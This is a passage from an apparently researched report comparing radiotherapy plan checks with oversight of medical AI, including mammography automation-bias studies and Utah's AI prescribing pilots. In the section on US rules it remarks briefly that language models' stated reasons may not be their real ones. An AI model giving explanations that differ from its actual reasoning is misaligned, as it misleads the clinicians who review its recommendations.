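*Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (Lack, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that checks the files at three Michigan departments every evening, so staff can correct mistakes before anyone builds a plan on them. In 2016 it found 84 errors, including 35 wrong patient details, 17 wrong tables for converting the scan into tissue density and 16 missing image slices. After the departments changed their procedures, the number fell to 44 in 2017. The team estimated that the program saved 795 hours in 2016, but the true saving was probably smaller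 because they used the longest likely time for each correction.

The program can also catch some cases of planning on the wrong scan, an error that physicists missed every time in the mock charts. It reads the scanner's name from the image file and raises an alert if the scanner does not belong to the departments. An old scan of the same patient taken on one of their scanners would not trigger the alert.

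The limits of rules follow from the data available to them:

| Error | Can a rule find it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and prescription give different doses | Yes | The software can compare two stored numbers |
| A contour skips a slice | Yes | The gap is visible in the data |
| No leaf positions in a plan that needs them | Yes | A required part of the file is missing |
| Margin of 3 mm instead of 6 mm | Sometimes | The software needs the directive's margin as data and has to measure the outlines |
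| Two fractions entered instead of three | Usually not | The plan agrees with the mistaken prescription |
| Complete target drawn in the wrong place | Usually not | The plan and its dose-volume histogram agree with the contour |
| Earlier radiotherapy that nobody entered | No | The software has nothing to compare |

The developers of the July 2026 tool still leave people to judge contour quality, the choice of scan, treatment history and whether the plan reflects the physician's intent. Most of the problems found in manual review of written directives were missing notes on earlier radiotherapy, the kind of information that was missing in Clarity PSO's case. A rule could require staff to answer a question about earlier treatment, but it could not verify the answer.

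### Evidence that automated checks help

*Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the University of Michigan automated 19 of the 33 items on a checklist. Patient delays fell by 60% in the six months after the tool's release. *Efficiency and safety increases* (Berry, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares 187 plan checks made before Memorial Sloan Kettering launched a similar tool with 186 made afterwards, and also reports improvements in speed and safety. As at Stanford, other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

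In a small test reported in *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*, staff assigned ten plans to a manual check and ten to a software-assisted check over the same period. Physicists found five errors in the manual group and only one in the software group, because planners had already corrected some errors before handing over the plans. Checks took an average of 11.1 minutes with the software and 21.7 minutes without it. The sample is too small to establish how many errors the tool prevents, but the time saved is useful if physicists spend it on contours and intent.

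The same paper reports that the share of failed items fell from 13.3% when planners first ran the software to 4.5% on the last run before approval. Planners evidently correct what the software flags. The software cannot show whether errors outside its rules also became less common, or whether people looked for them less carefully after it had passed a plan.

### Looking for unusual plans

A prescription can be wrong even when every record matches it, but software may still detect that it is unusual. Kalendralis, Luk and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks*, trained a model on past plans from Maastricht in the Netherlands and from Vermont and Washington in the United States. A Bayesian network represents how the probability of one fact depends on others. For a lung cancer patient prescribed 25 fractions, for example, the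 model calculates the probability of that number given the tumour and the rest of the plan, and raises an alert if the probability is below a threshold, such as 5%.

Unlike the rules, this check compares a treatment with those of earlier patients, so it could catch some errors that every comparison within the patient's own record would miss. For example, two fractions of 12 Gy may match the prescription and still be unusual among earlier patients' treatments.

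The clinics' incident reports contained too few errors for a proper test, so the team put simulated errors into 5% of the test plans. They measured performance as the chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a correct value; guessing would score 50%. In Vermont, a model trained on the hospital's own plans scored 92%. It was better at detecting a wrong table angle (99%) than a wrong number of fractions (74%), perhaps because several fraction schedules are normal for the same disease.

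Models performed much worse when they moved between hospitals with different practices. In Vermont, the model from Washington scored 85%, but the one from Maastricht scored 64%. For the number of beams, the Maastricht model did worse than guessing at both American hospitals, presumably because ordinary American plans were unusual by Dutch standards.

Even a model trained locally will miss a wrong prescription if that prescription is common for the type of cancer, and it may flag a correct one for a patient with unusual needs. A higher threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Kalendralis and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to each hospital's quality assurance team, which would need to test the model on the hospital's own plans before taking the lack of a flag as evidence that a prescription is correct.

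## Which practices could work in other areas of medicine

Radiotherapy is easier to check than most of medicine. Days usually pass between the planning scan and the first fraction, so a physicist can send a plan back without harming the patient. The dose is calculated from physics, so a second program can recalculate it. Departments agree on dose limits in gray before they see the plan, and someone from a second profession reviews the result. Staff can also freeze the plan so that the machine delivers the same beams the physicist approved.

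Few other medical decisions have all of these advantages. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may have to act within the hour, and no formula gives the right answer. Three decisions that software can support share some of the advantages:

| | Chemotherapy order | Screening mammogram | First acne prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a check | Usually hours or days | Days | Minutes, if the service promises speed |
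| Something to recalculate | Dose, from height and weight | No | No |
| Limits written in advance | Doses, blood counts, lifetime totals | A standard scale of suspicion | A list of permitted treatments |
| Second checker | Pharmacist | Often another radiologist | Pharmacist, who does not examine the skin |
| Fixed once approved | Yes, but blood counts change | Yes | Yes, but the skin changes |

### Recalculating a chemotherapy dose

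Hospital pharmacists verify chemotherapy orders before they prepare the drugs. The practice grew up separately from radiotherapy, so it is not a transfer, but it shows that independent recalculation works in another field with a computable dose. Many chemotherapy doses depend on the patient's body surface area, which a common formula estimates as

area in square metres = √(height in cm × weight in kg / 3,600)

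A man who is 180 cm tall and weighs 80 kg has a body surface area of 2.0 square metres. A usual dose of the drug docetaxel is 75 mg per square metre, so at that dose he should receive 150 mg. If the order is for 250 mg, a pharmacist can find the mistake with a calculator.

The check fails when both calculations use the same wrong input. Suppose a nurse reads the man's weight as 176 pounds and enters 176 in the field for kilograms. The formula gives 2.97 square metres and a dose of 222 mg, almost 50% more than he should get. A pharmacist who takes the weight from the same record also gets 222 mg. To catch the error, the pharmacist has to look at an earlier weight or at the patient.

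Missing treatment history causes the same problem in chemotherapy as in radiotherapy. The drug doxorubicin can damage the heart, and the risk rises with the total lifetime dose, so oncologists cap that dose. If a patient received half the permitted amount at another hospital and nobody recorded it, the new course can be unsafe even when every calculation for it is correct.

A 1994 accident at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston shows a further limit of checking a dose by recalculating it. Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the *Boston Globe*, was due to receive a high dose of cyclophosphamide spread over four days. She received the full four-day amount on each of the four days, and died. Pharmacists and nurses had handled the order without stopping it. Multiplying the ordered dose by her body surface area would probably have confirmed the figure. Catching the error required checking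 the trial protocol to see whether the dose was a daily amount or a total.

Besides the dose calculation, pharmacists also check blood counts, kidney function and the interval since the last cycle. But if software chose the drug as well as the dose, a correct dose calculation would be little evidence that the drug was right. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, became a cautionary example after reports that it gave inappropriate and potentially unsafe advice.

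### Wrong suggestions in mammography

A mammogram has no dose to recalculate, so the hospital needs to know how well its readers notice when the software is wrong. It can measure this by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each image was shown with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

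| Experience of reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group's accuracy fell by nearly half when the suggestions were wrong. The figures compare images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, rather than aided with unaided reading, so some of the gap could be because the second set of images was harder. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore takes the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how much accuracy would fall in ordinary screening.

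A lower error rate would make the problem harder to see. If one suggestion in 100 were wrong and the very experienced readers behaved as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy would fall from 82.3% to 81.9%. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would not notice, even though the readers would misread most of the affected women's images.

Readers can also become less careful when software flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the software missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. That study was small too, and its organisers had filled the test set with errors.

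A very large trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, had a better result than these experiments. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard, or read with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk, and most mammograms then went to a single radiologist. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), which is some reassurance that the single readers had not missed more. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

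The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A trial can show that readers and software together find more cancers even if the readers follow most of the software's mistakes, provided the mistakes are rare and the software often helps. It cannot show which mistakes readers fail to catch. To find out, a screening programme could add old mammograms with known outcomes, paired with deliberately wrong suggestions, to the daily list and withdraw them before anyone writes to a patient. So far, the case for doing this rests on an analogy with the faulty plans hidden in chart rounds. Researchers have tested planted errors in mammography experiments, but the evidence Sánchez reviews includes no routine programme.

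Such tests need cases with a known right answer. Biopsies and years of follow-up provide one for old mammograms. For open-ended diagnosis, experimenters have to write the cases themselves, as in a trial by Qazi and colleagues that Sánchez describes. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received a language model's advice with serious errors inserted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial shows that these physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after the course, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

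### Limits and staged approval in Utah's acne pilot

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. Under one of these, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in October 2026 in which software issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults send pictures of their face and answer questions, and the software picks a topical treatment from a set of approved pathways. It cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

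The fixed pathways, like the limits in a planning directive, are written before the recommendation. They prevent bizarre prescriptions, and an auditor can check them without understanding the model. But they do not establish that the patient has acne, so a cream from the approved list can be the wrong treatment if the patient has another condition that looks similar in a photograph. Similarly, a radiotherapy plan can meet every limit even when the target is drawn in the wrong place.

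A written rule can also be based on the wrong quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose audit Sánchez summarises, examined a commercial program that used past spending as a stand-in for illness when selecting patients for extra care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so many Black patients who needed help were not selected. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original program met its stated objective, so checking it against that objective would not have revealed the problem. Organ dose is a closer stand-in for harm than spending is for illness, though the British proton trial showed that even dose can improve without a benefit patients notice.

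Physician review of Nolla's prescriptions loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

In radiotherapy, each patient's plan passes through every stage of approval, whereas in Utah the stages apply to the software. A physician's approval is required for the 50th patient, but by the 5,000th it has been replaced by the software's good record with earlier patients. This is closer to how hospitals gradually reduce their supervision of trainees.

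If the physicians find no faulty prescription among the 100 patients in the first stage, the true rate could still be about 3%. Assuming one prescription per patient and reviewers who recognise every fault, a fault that occurs once in 200 prescriptions has a 61% chance of going undetected in the first stage. By the end of the second stage, after 600 patients, that chance falls to 5%. From the second stage on, however, the patient may already be using the cream when the reviewer finds the mistake. That is tolerable for most skin treatments because the patient can stop, but a fraction of radiotherapy cannot be reversed once it is delivered.

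Another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric medicines, must meet a numerical threshold before it moves to the next stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 renewals before the prescriptions go out, and the pilot advances only if they agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the threshold rises to more than 99%. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would meet it about 13% of the time, but would almost certainly fail the second.

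The mammography experiment suggests that agreement is a weak measure if the physician sees the software's choice first. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this would be stronger evidence if they had recorded their own choices beforehand. A better test for advancing to the next stage would hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases. A clinic should also restart the first stage when the company changes the model, for the same reason that a changed radiotherapy plan needs new approvals. Both suggestions are based on analogies with radiotherapy and reader studies, not on results from Utah.

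### What the older renewal pilot has shown so far

Nolla's pilot is too new to have results, but Utah's first pilot has run since January 2026. It uses software from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Deseret News (2026) reports that a physician authorises every request in the first phase, and that the software must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before it can move on.

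Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives figures that the company reported to the state. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the quota, that is enough to fill it in at most two of the nine classes. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The company publicly reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. These statements can all be true, since 3% of several hundred renewals could include those 13.

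The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents at about three months. The company graded its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to mislead the software found vulnerabilities, which the office judged unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

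A more basic doubt is whether the software has the data it needs. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, needs blood tests to be used safely. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can read laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The remedy is to require the necessary result before the software may decide, and to refer the patient if it is missing.

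### Showing alternatives with their costs

A radiotherapy planner can compute two plans for one patient and tell the oncologist, for example, that allowing 1 Gy more to the spinal cord reduces the parotid dose by 1.5 Gy. To do this in other areas of medicine, software needs an estimate of what each option would do to the same patient, in terms that the patient or physician can compare.

Breast cancer treatment already has something similar. Predict, an online tool that oncologists use in Britain and elsewhere, estimates a woman's chance of survival after surgery alone and with each additional treatment. Suppose it estimates that 85 of 100 similar women would be alive after ten years without chemotherapy and 87 with it. If all 100 had chemotherapy, two more would be alive after ten years, and the other 98 would go through it without that benefit. A patient can weigh this trade-off, though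 the harms are harder to put into one number than survival is.

So far, these practices have worked in other areas of medicine where researchers have followed thousands of treated patients with the same disease. Even there, the estimates describe groups of patients, whereas a radiotherapy dose calculation uses the patient's own anatomy. Most diagnoses have no comparable calculation, and applying the practices to general AI advice is only an analogy. A language model can easily list three options with a percentage beside each, but the percentages may not be based on any data.

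The one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review suggests why the form of the advice matters. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with either GPT-4 or only ordinary reference sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, no real difference, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old. The physicians using it may have ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions, and the trial did not establish which. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a finished diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Showing the evidence for and against each alternative might make a diagnosis easier to check, but the trial did not test this.

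### Logs and a way to stop

A log is easier to transfer than a dose limit because almost any software can keep one. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* reports that Doctronic's system logs every decision for health systems and regulators to audit. The log needs to link each decision to what happened to the patient afterwards.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, is the best argument for such links. Outside researchers compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so a physician who approved or dismissed each one would have had little chance of noticing this, but a monthly count of missed cases and false alerts could have shown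 it early. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* attributes the failure largely to training on tidy historical records that relied on billing codes.

Some of the Utah pilots also have the stop action that the SAGE planning agent lacked. Legion's software has to hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. In defence of the programme, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) wrote that pharmacists as well as patients can request a physician's review in the renewal pilot. Such requests are a useful addition because they don't depend on the software detecting its own mistake.

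Software can safely stop partway through a case only if someone is available to take over. A Google programme that screened for diabetic eye disease in Thailand struggled partly because its software could not handle poor-quality images and fragile local infrastructure. Software that hands over most of its cases also saves less work than one would expect from its accuracy. If clinicians had to handle all of the Doctronic requests that the AI did not complete, roughly three quarters of the total, the AI saved only a modest amount of work.

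*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* proposes bringing the idea back to radiotherapy by requiring physician review whenever the target overlaps heavily with an organ or the software's outline is uncertain. The first trigger would have applied to the three rejected plans at Heidelberg, all of which had such an overlap. The second works only if the measured uncertainty is high when the outline is wrong, which each hospital would have to test on its own scans.

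### What American and European rules require

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

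Until January 2026, the FDA expected software under this exemption to offer a list of options. Under its revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the other conditions hold. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The change removes a small legal incentive to show alternatives. It also relies heavily on the assumptions that clinicians who can review the software's reasons will do so and that the stated reasons are the real ones. The second assumption is doubtful for language models.

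Radiotherapy planning and mammography software are devices because they analyse images. Nolla's software also works from pictures and gives its result to patients, so the exemption probably does not cover it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the product is a device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission and had it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permits and states that it is not an endorsement.

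The European Union's AI Act goes further on records and supervision. High-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices, must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Companies and hospitals that hold these logs must keep them for at least six months. Makers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it with a button or similar control. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

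None of these duties applies to medical AI yet. Sánchez reports that an amending regulation, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Only some other parts of the Act are already in force, including transparency rules that began in August 2026.

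The legal minimum of six months is short for radiotherapy, where some side effects appear years after treatment. A department that kept its planning logs only that long could lose them before it had any reason to look at them. The Act also does not require a medical system's log to include rejected options or the physician's reasons, so a hospital that wants those has to ask for them when it buys the software.

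### Should a named physician approve every decision?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that "there is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization" and recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family physician, told the Associated Press that patients he sees after six months have often had a change in their health. At that visit, a patient might mention a new symptom that no form had asked about.

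Approval before the event can also prevent harm that a later review could only limit. It also lets patients know whom to hold responsible. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when a physician wrongly renews a medicine, there is a named person with a licence, a board and an insurer. With automated renewal, responsibility is spread among the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. They report that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Utah's agreement with Nolla forbids terms that limit Nolla's liability for harm from the software's output, which deals with part of this objection without requiring physician approval.

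The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design itself because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the medicines in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but worries about scope creep. A rule that a physician must always approve is at least hard to weaken gradually.

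The opposing case rests on how approval works in practice. Sánchez writes that a physician can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Reviewers in the planted-error experiments missed many mistakes even when they looked, and training did not protect the physicians in Qazi's trial. A signature then shifts the blame to someone who had little chance of catching the error, and it may reassure others into no longer checking.

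Drug Topics (2026) reports that in the later phases of the Doctronic pilot in Utah, when the AI decides on renewals by itself, the prescription will still list one of the company's physicians as the prescriber. The company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable. A patient harmed by a renewal would therefore have a named physician to hold responsible, though that physician may never have seen the request.

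An autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease also provides a precedent for working without physician approval. In a trial of 900 people, it had to meet endpoints fixed in advance, without a specialist checking the images. It found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Where specialists are scarce, people may otherwise get no screening. But the task was narrow, and the patients it referred still went to a doctor for treatment.

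The choice between the two positions depends partly on how well automated rules can pick out the dangerous cases. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions and ten are faulty. A physician who spends one minute on each uses 1,000 minutes and, at the 55% detection rate from the chart rounds, catches five or six of the faulty ones. If rules instead refer 100 prescriptions to the physician, who spends ten minutes on each and recognises 90% of the faults among them, the total time is the same. This second arrangement catches more faults only if the rules refer at least seven of the ten faulty prescriptions. Rules that compare doses, allergies and recent blood tests might manage that. Rules without access to the blood tests probably would not, and for a service using them the licensing board has the stronger argument.

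Sampling adds little protection for the individual patient. If a physician also checks 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions at random, the sample will contain an average of 0.5 faulty ones. But after ten such samples, the service will have found about five faults in 500 checks and can roughly estimate its true error rate, which routine approval never allows. This works only if the physician decides on each sampled case before seeing what the software chose.

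Letting software prescribe without physician approval is reasonable to try for an acne cream, because the patient can stop using it and a physician who looks briefly at the same photographs adds little. The approach is poorly suited to outlining a tumour, because the oncologist may know from an examination or an MRI scan where the cancer extends, the software may not, and nobody can undo the dose. Automated checks could still replace some of the physician's and physicist's work on a plan, such as comparing its fractions and beam angles with the record, and leave them more time for the target. Any service's records should distinguish prescriptions that a physician reviewed from those that only carry a physician's name.
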